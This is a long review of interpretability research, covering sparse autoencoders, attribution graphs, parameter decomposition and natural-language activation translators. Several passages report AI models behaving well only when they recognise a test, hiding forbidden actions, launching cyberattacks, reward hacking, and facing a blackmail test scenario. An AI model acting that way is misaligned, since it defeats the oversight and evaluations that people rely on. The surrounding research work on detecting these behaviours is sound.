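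"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be divided by training a second SAE on their directions, as if these were activation vectors. The second SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that received only the labels of the pieces picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

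The incentive to learn compound latents is clearer. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can represent each object with two active latents out of six (one for each colour and one for each shape) or one active latent out of nine (one for each combination). The sparsity penalty favours the second option, so it pushes a large SAE away from composition, which lets a network apply what it has learned about red triangles to red squares.

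Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and pairing up the latents as closely as possible. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the latents had a close counterpart. For smaller SAEs trained on a smaller model, 42% did, and even across nine of these SAEs, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. Many of the unmatched latents had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

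Leask and colleagues had found that SAEs of the same size shared 94% of their latents. The two results are compatible because the SAEs differed in design. Leask and colleagues used the sparsity penalty described earlier, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. The 30% figure describes one design at one size, since Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between SAEs trained with a penalty and less agreement as dictionaries grew.

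*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers some support for the method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing a set of stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were also less interesting, as 39% of their labels mentioned a fragment of a word, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

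The unstable directions differed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had directions of their own and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Latents can divide up a crowded plane in many equally good ways, and each SAE learned a different one. The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. With more training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. SAEs with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

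### Circles and the space between the days

When many latents share a plane, they may represent something other than a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by grouping latents with similar directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstruction from one group placed the seven days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

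Any set of directions can span a plane, so calling a feature multidimensional requires a stricter definition. A feature counts as irreducibly multidimensional if it can't be split into independent features, such as latitude and longitude, or into features that never occur together, such as dog breeds. In practice, this could be measured only by degree, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups.

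They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 right, and Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, got 31. On similar questions about months, they scored 143 and 125 out of 144. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole layer from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, so a circle by itself doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

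The intervention shows that Mistral and Llama read the starting day from the circle, but not how they do the addition. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama answers such questions using base-10 addition, as if the days were ordinary numbers.

If "day of the week" is one feature, the circle refutes the strong linear representation hypothesis, which says that every feature is a single direction. The circle is still compatible with the idea that an activation vector is a sum of contributions from separate features. Engels and colleagues kept that idea but let each contribution occupy a small subspace instead of a line. They found few other clear examples of multidimensional features and couldn't tell whether such features were rare or their search had missed them.

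By 2026 researchers had reported many other curved representations, including a helix for numbers and structures for places, colours and beliefs. The researchers often fit a smooth curve through a few observed points and assume that the space between the points also means something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this assumption with weekdays, as the representation of "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday.

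Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the assumption, mainly on a version of Llama. They moved the activation around the circle in equal steps early in the network. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it moved the activation in a late layer, close to the output.

They also looked for anything that the gaps might represent:

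- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.
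- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" did not put the activation between the two days. It stayed close to one day's spoke, the line from the centre of the circle through that day, and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain.
- **Ordinary text.** Days in web pages seemed to be scattered widely, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After subtracting that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

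These results favour seven separate states over a continuous ring, at least for weekdays, which are themselves discrete. The study leaves continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

The results also lend some support to the linear representation hypothesis. If each day has its own spoke and distance along it corresponds to certainty, the weekdays can be described as seven directions whose lengths give their strengths. Neighbouring directions would overlap heavily, with a cosine of about 0.6, but the toy model's pentagon shows that overlap does little harm when features rarely occur together. Whether the strong hypothesis holds depends on whether the feature is taken to be "the day of the week" or "Monday", much as the conclusion about the Othello network depended on whether a piece was described as "black" or "mine".

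### Good labels for untrained networks

Kolen had found convincing clusters in untrained recurrent networks, and Adebayo and colleagues had drawn convincing heat maps from random image networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on public Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights.

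People can't label millions of latents by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The labelling model reads passages that activate a latent, writes a label, and uses the label to predict whether highlighted words in other passages activate the latent too. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE this way. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

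The labels for the random networks accurately described what the latents responded to, which was usually a single word or a few words. Text already contains such patterns, and random weights don't destroy them. If a layer's input is a sum of feature vectors, multiplying it by any weight matrix gives a sum of new vectors with the same strengths. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, but did not settle which effect matters more.

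The study explicitly rejects the conclusion that SAEs find nothing the models learned in training. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. The difference in label scores between trained and random models was also larger for the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier comparison using a one-layer transformer. Other researchers had found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

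The result does rule out using a high average label score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. A better test is whether latents reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though the labels could still score well.

### Against simpler tools

Someone who wants to detect a known problem in a model may not care whether latents are the model's true units, as long as they help detect the problem. Two studies from 2025 tested whether they do by comparing SAEs with ordinary probes.

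Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers built on SAE latents on 113 datasets, under conditions in which they expected a dictionary of ready-made concepts to help, such as few training examples, many wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The SAE classifiers outperformed other methods on some datasets. But users have to choose a method before seeing the test results, and adding SAE classifiers to the methods they could choose from brought no consistent improvement.

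Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests phrased differently from those in the training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect on both kinds. A classifier that used one SAE latent did much worse, and one that used about twenty did well on familiar requests but fell behind on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. SAEs trained on chat data reduced the gap but did not close it. In the spelling study, SAEs also failed to match a linear probe at recognising first letters.

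Defenders reply that these comparisons favor probes because they involve only concepts that someone has already labelled. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that people should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead of acting on known ones. An earlier method by Samuel Marks and colleagues shows how this can help. Their classifier was meant to predict people's professions but relied on gender, and a person could read the labels of its latents and ablate the irrelevant ones.

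This reply is reasonable, but methods for discovery should be compared with a baseline too. Kantamneni and colleagues had also tried using SAEs to find misleading correlations and bad labels in datasets. The SAEs looked promising until simple methods without an SAE did about as well.

### Planning a rhyme

The most impressive discoveries have come from attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model. An attribution graph tries to show how the latents active on a particular prompt produce one another and the output. It uses a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output there and in all later layers. To make a graph, a researcher does the following:

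1. Run the model on the prompt, substitute the transcoder's latents for the neurons, and add an error term wherever the two differ, so that the output stays the same.
2. Keep the model's attention weights fixed, and calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later latent and to the output.
3. Remove the latents and connections that contribute little, and label what remains.
4. Inhibit or strengthen some of the latents in the original model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

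Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had expected it to pick a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "habit", and injecting "green" produced one that ended in "green". Interventions like these changed the last word as intended in about 70% of cases across 25 poems.

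This is much stronger evidence than a well-labelled latent, because the result contradicted the researchers' expectations and the interventions changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But the method takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another, and its error terms stand for computation that the latents miss. The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

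A test on a task that people already understand had mixed results. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 completes with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had traced this ability to particular neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 latents, made a graph for the 1711 sentence, and looked at how the graph's most influential latents behaved for about 100 starting years.

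The graph found latents for large numbers without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. It also found an unexpected latent that promotes even numbers after odd ones and responds to the "and" in "pros and cons". But the latent that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, and a third, ranked 14th of 137, favoured smaller years. Some of these oddities may come from choosing the latents with a single prompt, and Goodfire noted that its method for measuring their effects was designed for neurons and may not suit transcoders. The replication therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that graphs find relevant latents than to the claim that they recover the model's actual procedure.

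Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, shows why a latent's label alone is a weak guide to how a model reaches its answer. When a model answered that grass is green, two of its active latents looked almost the same, responding to similar text about green and promoting similar words. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second latent concerned the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the question was about the code for green, inhibiting this latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

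Anthropic then assembled ten groups of similar-looking latents, in each of which only one affected the answer, and had a language model rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.446, barely better than guessing, when it used the standard descriptions of what activates a latent and which words it promotes. Adding information about the later latents each one influences improved the score to 0.355. Most latents should be easier to tell apart than these look-alikes, but look-alikes are the cases where a researcher would need the descriptions.

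### Where each claim stands

| Claim | Status in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough SAE finds a model's one complete set of features | Fell for current SAEs | The dictionary changes with its size and, in many designs, with the random starting weights |
| A silent latent means that its concept is absent | Fell | More specific latents absorb the general one |
| A high average label score shows that an SAE found something learned | Fell | SAEs on random networks can score as well |
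| SAEs detect known concepts better than simple probes do | Fell in the tests so far | Probes did as well or better, especially on unfamiliar data |
| Every feature is a single direction | Narrowed | Weekdays and months form circles, though one could count each day as a separate feature |
| Latents are the model's own units | Narrowed to latents that recur across runs and affect the output as their labels imply | Stable latents carry most of the information, but similar labels can hide different effects |
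| Attribution graphs show how a model reached its answer | Narrowed to parts of the process on some prompts | Interventions confirm individual steps, but attention and the error terms remain unexplained |
| Some directions have a stable meaning, and changing them changes behaviour as predicted | Stands | Interventions have confirmed it in several models |
| SAEs and transcoders can reveal things that researchers did not expect | Stands | The planned rhyme contradicted the researchers' own prediction |

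## Is this a cycle of paradigms, and what is replacing the current one?

By mid-2025, several of the strongest claims for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had failed, and some of the method's developers were looking for alternatives. In June, one of them, Sharkey, argued that interpretability was in its second crisis of the kind Kuhn described. If he is right, the next approach may change what counts as an explanation and make much of the SAE work obsolete, but that work should stay useful if the field mostly accumulates tools.

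### An inherited paradigm

Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability, though often called "pre-paradigmatic", has always had a paradigm, which it took from connectionism and from computational neuroscience, the study of how brains compute. It inherited the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many units, and that several representations can be added together over the same units. Many of its methods also match those of neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel looked for the images that most excited a cat's brain cell, and neuroscientists have long burned or cooled parts of brains to see what stops working. The standards of success are similar too. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human brain cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

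Within this paradigm Sharkey sees smaller ones, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that deep networks had any readable structure, so showing that one did was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, which began to ease in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and the SAEs that followed. He thinks the second wave reached its own crisis in 2025. The problems he lists include feature absorption, the way a dictionary's features depend on its size, and questions that SAEs were never equipped to answer, such as why features form particular shapes and what it means for one feature to extend over several layers. He thinks the last straw was the finding by Lewis Smith and colleagues that SAEs detected harmful requests worse than simple probes did.

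The first of these crises does not fit Kuhn's concept well. By Sharkey's own account, neuroscientists already knew about cells with mixed responses and already had sparse coding, the method behind SAEs. The solution therefore came from the inherited paradigm, and nobody had to give up its fundamentals. Kuhn would have called this a puzzle solved by normal science. Sharkey partly accepts this, since he describes normal science as a series of small paradigm shifts, but he is then using "crisis" in a much milder sense than Kuhn did.

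Some readers of Sharkey's essay also objected that by "pre-paradigmatic" people just mean that the field lacks a *good* paradigm, which he hardly disputes. He granted that the field could well count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning, and he doubted that settling the question would change what researchers should do.

A reader with a background in neuroscience found some of the parallels shallow. The reader argued that researchers in every experimental science turn something up or down to see what happens, so ablation would surely have arisen without neuroscience. The reader also said that the shared ideas date from a time when psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers worked closely together, so they don't belong to neuroscience alone. This seems right about ablation, but sparse coding, which came to SAEs from research on vision, is stronger evidence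 for Sharkey's view.

The most damaging objection was that Sharkey leaves out research on explainable AI by people outside the mechanistic interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe had described this division in 2024. They found that "mechanistic" has a narrow technical meaning, which requires a claim about causes, and a broad one, which covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular community or to the whole field of interpretability. They traced this confusion to two groups. One grew out of natural language processing research and had studied probes and attention for years. The other formed around AI safety, with its own funding and publication venues, and its label became popular enough for the older group to adopt it.

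Including the older group changes Sharkey's account. His first wave omits probes and the dispute over attention weights, although both date from the same years. NLP researchers were already studying directions in activation space before 2022, and Elazar and colleagues had deleted directions from BERT to see what information the model used. The move from neurons to directions looks sudden only to someone who follows a single community. When both communities are included, the field from 2012 to 2021 looks more like electrical research before Franklin, which was divided into rival camps.

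Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, proposed a much longer cycle. He argued that a sequence of early successes, a philosophical critique and then unexpected difficulties had recurred almost exactly every thirty years, in 1958, 1988 and 2018. His cycle includes programs that didn't use neural networks, such as the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

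The regularity depends heavily on how he assigns dates. The critiques he assigns to 1958 include Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, although those he assigns to 1988 did appear that year. Three dates would also be too few to establish a cycle, and networks kept improving after 2018. He is also writing about what AI systems can do, which is a poor guide to whether anyone can explain them. In 2018, for example, Adebayo and colleagues discredited several kinds of heat map used to explain image networks, at a time when the networks themselves were doing very well.

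### What each wave kept

If the field accumulates, each wave should have kept most of what the previous one had.

| Transition | Kept | Dropped or neglected | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons to 1980s connectionism | Learning by correcting errors; the idea of distributed memory | Hidden units with fixed, random inputs | Hidden units that learn |
| Connectionism to heat maps, single neurons and probes | Backpropagation; reading a unit's weights; ablation | Networks as theories of the mind; the problem of storing who did what to whom | Methods for very large networks; from 2018, regular use of controls |
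| Heat maps, single neurons and probes to linear representation and superposition | Probes; labelling by strongest examples; ablation and patching | The single neuron as the natural unit | Large dictionaries of directions, learned without labels |

Researchers have largely kept their older tools while adding new ones. They first used backpropagation to train networks, then to produce heat maps, and they now use gradients to help draw attribution graphs. Probes drew criticism but stayed in use and found practical applications. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is earning its reward by cheating instead of doing the task.

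Findings do not always carry over from one paradigm to the next. A researcher who has labelled BERT's neurons and then switches to a dictionary of directions has to start labelling again. Some good ideas also fell out of use, such as Smolensky's work on binding and Plaut and Shallice's comparisons of many versions of one network.

Researchers have accumulated tools and proposed a succession of units, but only the succession of units resembles a series of paradigms. No proposed unit has won over the whole field, as Franklin's theory did in electricity research. SAEs came closest, because for about two years a large group of researchers worked on the same puzzle with the same method, though they had no agreed definition of a feature.

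### Dividing the weights

Sharkey hopes that a method called parameter decomposition will resolve the problems of SAEs. It divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. The method treats the weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components, each of which should carry out one mechanism. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the network's output on inputs that have nothing to do with the sky.

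Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same weights, so the method uses three criteria to choose between them. The components must be faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights. They should be minimal, meaning as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input. They should also be simple, meaning each contains as little machinery as possible.

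The 1986 symmetry network is small enough to illustrate these criteria. Twelve weights connect its six inputs to its two hidden units. We could keep all twelve together, divide them by which half of the input row they come from, or divide them by which hidden unit they lead to. All three options are faithful. We can compare them on the other criteria by counting how many components each of the 64 input patterns needs. The remaining components count as unneeded only if we can remove any combination of them without changing the network's answer.

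| Division of the twelve weights | Components needed, added up over all 64 patterns | Weights in each component |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 56 | 12 |
| Left half and right half of the row | 70 | 6 |
| Hidden unit A and hidden unit B | 56 | 6 |

Dividing by halves does worst because of patterns like 100001. With the weights from one half removed, the network responds as if that half were empty and wrongly classifies the pattern as asymmetric. The single block needs no more components than the division by hidden unit, but its components are twice as large. The division by hidden unit therefore does best on the criteria, and it is also the division one finds by reading the weights.

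In theory, this approach avoids several faults of SAEs. For example, it limits feature splitting, because the components must add up to a fixed set of weights. It also defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The circle of weekdays would then need no special treatment, because a mechanism that works on a plane would have a two-dimensional feature.

The researcher Adam Shai doubted that decomposing parameters was a new paradigm. He replaced "parameters" with "activations" in Sharkey's argument and found that it still read like a case for a new approach, even though the field was already decomposing activations. Sharkey answered that he had not called it a new paradigm, and that a method designed to repair SAEs would naturally resemble them. Another reader pointed out that researchers might explain many small components and be left with a large one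 that nobody understands, much like the error term of an SAE. A third asked what happens if many mechanisms use the same weights at full strength, in which case the only valid component might be the entire network.

In 2025 there was not enough evidence to settle these objections. Sharkey wrote that the existing methods were not robust enough, and did not work on large enough networks, to show that they solved the problems in practice. Soon afterwards he, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun published *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a more reliable version that needs less computation, but they tested it on models only slightly larger than before. The method also does not establish whether a network has one correct division into parts. My three candidates for the symmetry network were easy to rank, but in a large network a simpler set of components may be less minimal, and someone has to decide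 how to weigh simplicity against minimality.

### Judging methods by tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to the disappointments by changing its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team explained why it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a practical goal for AI safety, picks a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

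The team's leading example came from Anthropic, and Neel Nanda used it the next day to open his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They calculated this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

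Google DeepMind drew the same lesson from its own work. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with few latents, and later concluded that they had learned little from this about what SAEs were good for. They learned much more by trying to use SAEs, as when they compared them with simple probes. The team still values SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

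The team warns that judging by tasks has its own risks. A lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss real deception. In the Sonnet experiment, the subtracted direction might have included something related to misalignment, in which case the experiment would have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. The team thinks this is unlikely but says that researchers should check for it. Checking requires finding out what the direction represents, which is the kind of understanding the task was supposed to make unnecessary. McCloskey raised the same difficulty about connectionist networks in 1991.

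The researcher Richard Ngo objected that asking about impact in advance steers people away from important science. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental improvements. They disagreed less about whether anyone could know in advance that incremental work would succeed. Shah accepted that it might prevent a catastrophe without anyone being able to predict that it would, while Ngo wants methods whose success we could recognise beforehand.

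The Google DeepMind team answers that understanding can also be a task. For example, someone who claims that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests can predict that removing the direction will stop the refusals, and then check. This is a good way to test an explanation, but Ngo's worry is about how people find explanations. The team's advice to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks will not reassure him.

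A year later Anthropic made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the company's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He gave practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Some had also launched cyberattacks on real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

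Kuhn thought a crisis could end in a paradigm shift or with scientists setting the problem aside for a later generation. The second outcome fits both laboratories better. Neither claims to have refuted the idea that networks can be fully explained, and Google DeepMind calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several.

### Translating activations into sentences

Among the tools that Lindsey considers promising are ones that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the best-known version. It resembles an SAE that uses English text in place of a dictionary of directions, and it has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

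1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector *h* in place of a word and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector *ĥ*, its best guess at the original.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and rewards the verbalizer with −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so descriptions that lead to better guesses become more likely.

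Without initial training, a verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train it to produce another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations at that stage, and 60% to 80% by the end of training.

Sentences can express things that a list of latents cannot. For example, a list of latents for Alice, Bob and lending does not show who lent the book to whom, which was Smolensky's old problem.

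Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

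In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this.

They also changed descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, they instructed the model to give an odd number but revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than when they added a random vector. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, they changed "rabbit"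 to "mouse", and the model then wrote "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The reward experiment is better evidence because its edit did not mention odd numbers, while the rhyme edit contained the word they hoped to produce.

### What the translator invents

The training requires only that a description help the reconstructor, and a false statement can do that. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but two of the surnames sound rather like Grizzell, which may be why they were useful.

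Lek and colleagues tested the four translators that Anthropic had released for public models. A separate language model, given each description but not the original text, answered questions about the text and tried to pick its real continuation from ten options. Another model checked every claim in the description against the text.

| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims that the text contradicted or did not support |
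|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are therefore informative even though most of their individual claims lack support. A correct statement about an unspoken thought would also have no support in the text, so the last column does not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. But only claims about the text can be checked directly, and those score poorly.

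Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found many false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained new translators for three models, the rate rose as the reconstructions improved. They traced part of the problem to the reward. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The description therefore doesn't improve the reconstructor's guess or increase the verbalizer's reward. Lek and colleagues instead trained the reconstructor to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation, a task where knowing "horizontal" does help. In three models, this limited the growth of unsupported claims and kept most of the gain in usefulness, but the new reward still does not require the claims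 to be true.

Anthropic's researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several nearby words. Both rules worked for claims about the text, since broad claims and repeated ones were more often true. It is unknown whether they also work for claims about a model's thoughts.

A verbalizer's description can also be correct for the wrong reason. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might recover the text from the activation and then add its own interpretation. This matters most for a claim important to Anthropic, that models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him or mention a test, but the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations included the thought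 that the scenario seemed constructed to manipulate it. The verbalizer could have recovered the story from the activations and reached that conclusion itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such descriptions appear when they should. The descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made a test more realistic. Neither result rules out that the verbalizer was relying on the text, because a more realistic story also contains fewer signs of a test. In a better check, they changed the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested, and the descriptions changed as expected. This shows that the verbalizer responds to the activations, but not that the model had the suspicion in the first place.

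Another approach is to study models that conceal something the researchers know. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Translators made for the original models, and not trained further, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied it from the models' answers, but they might have guessed it from the hints. A useful comparison would be how often a language model names the word after reading only the text.

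*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to limit such guessing by having one model write down what an activation contains without seeing the questions that will be asked about it. Other tools combine describing the activation with answering questions. The guessing is a larger version of the problem that Hewitt and Liang found with powerful probes, since a verbalizer has billions of weights. As with probes, even a perfectly accurate verbalizer would not show whether the model being studied uses the information.

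Simpler translators are less able to make things up. Anthropic has also developed the Jacobian lens, which lists words associated with an activation instead of writing sentences about it. It multiplies the activation by one fixed table of numbers per layer, estimated by averaging over many positions in text. An improved version in October 2026 mostly discards the noisiest positions and filters out spurious words. A fixed table cannot produce a story about a Russian-speaking user, whether invented or accurate. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

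## Why do the same errors keep returning?

Researchers got convincing results from untrained networks with clusters in 1994, heat maps in 2018 and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025. Carelessness is a poor explanation for such a regular pattern. Elman put the best objection to his own study in a footnote, and Bricken and colleagues ran better controls than almost anyone before them.

Neuroscientists have made similar errors about brains. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in both neuroscience and AI interpretability that find a component with a causal effect on some behaviour and treat this as an explanation, without saying what the component does. The two fields study very different objects but use many of the same methods, so the methods are more likely to be causing the errors.

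### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. In interpretability, a "dead salmon" is a case where a complete analysis explains a system in terms of something the system is known not to contain. The paper sorts the field's failures into four types, each with an example earlier in this history.

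| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random starting weights or the number of tests | The label of BERT's neuron 221 changed with the collection of text |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Linear probes for black and white pieces did poorly on the Othello network |
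| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Very different attention weights gave the same verdict on a film review |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe read verb tense from a network that had no use for it |

Researchers can handle estimation error with ordinary statistics and detect misspecification by reporting how well the best explanation fits. They can address much of the mismatch problem by using a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Non-identifiability is harder to remove because it can persist even with a perfect fit and unlimited data of the same kind.

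### Six hundred tests of nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes its own version of the dead salmon experiment, using the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged each layer's activation vectors over each sentence, and split the averages into principal components. They then tested whether each component correlated with the sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Some components passed the usual significance test, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment with some success.

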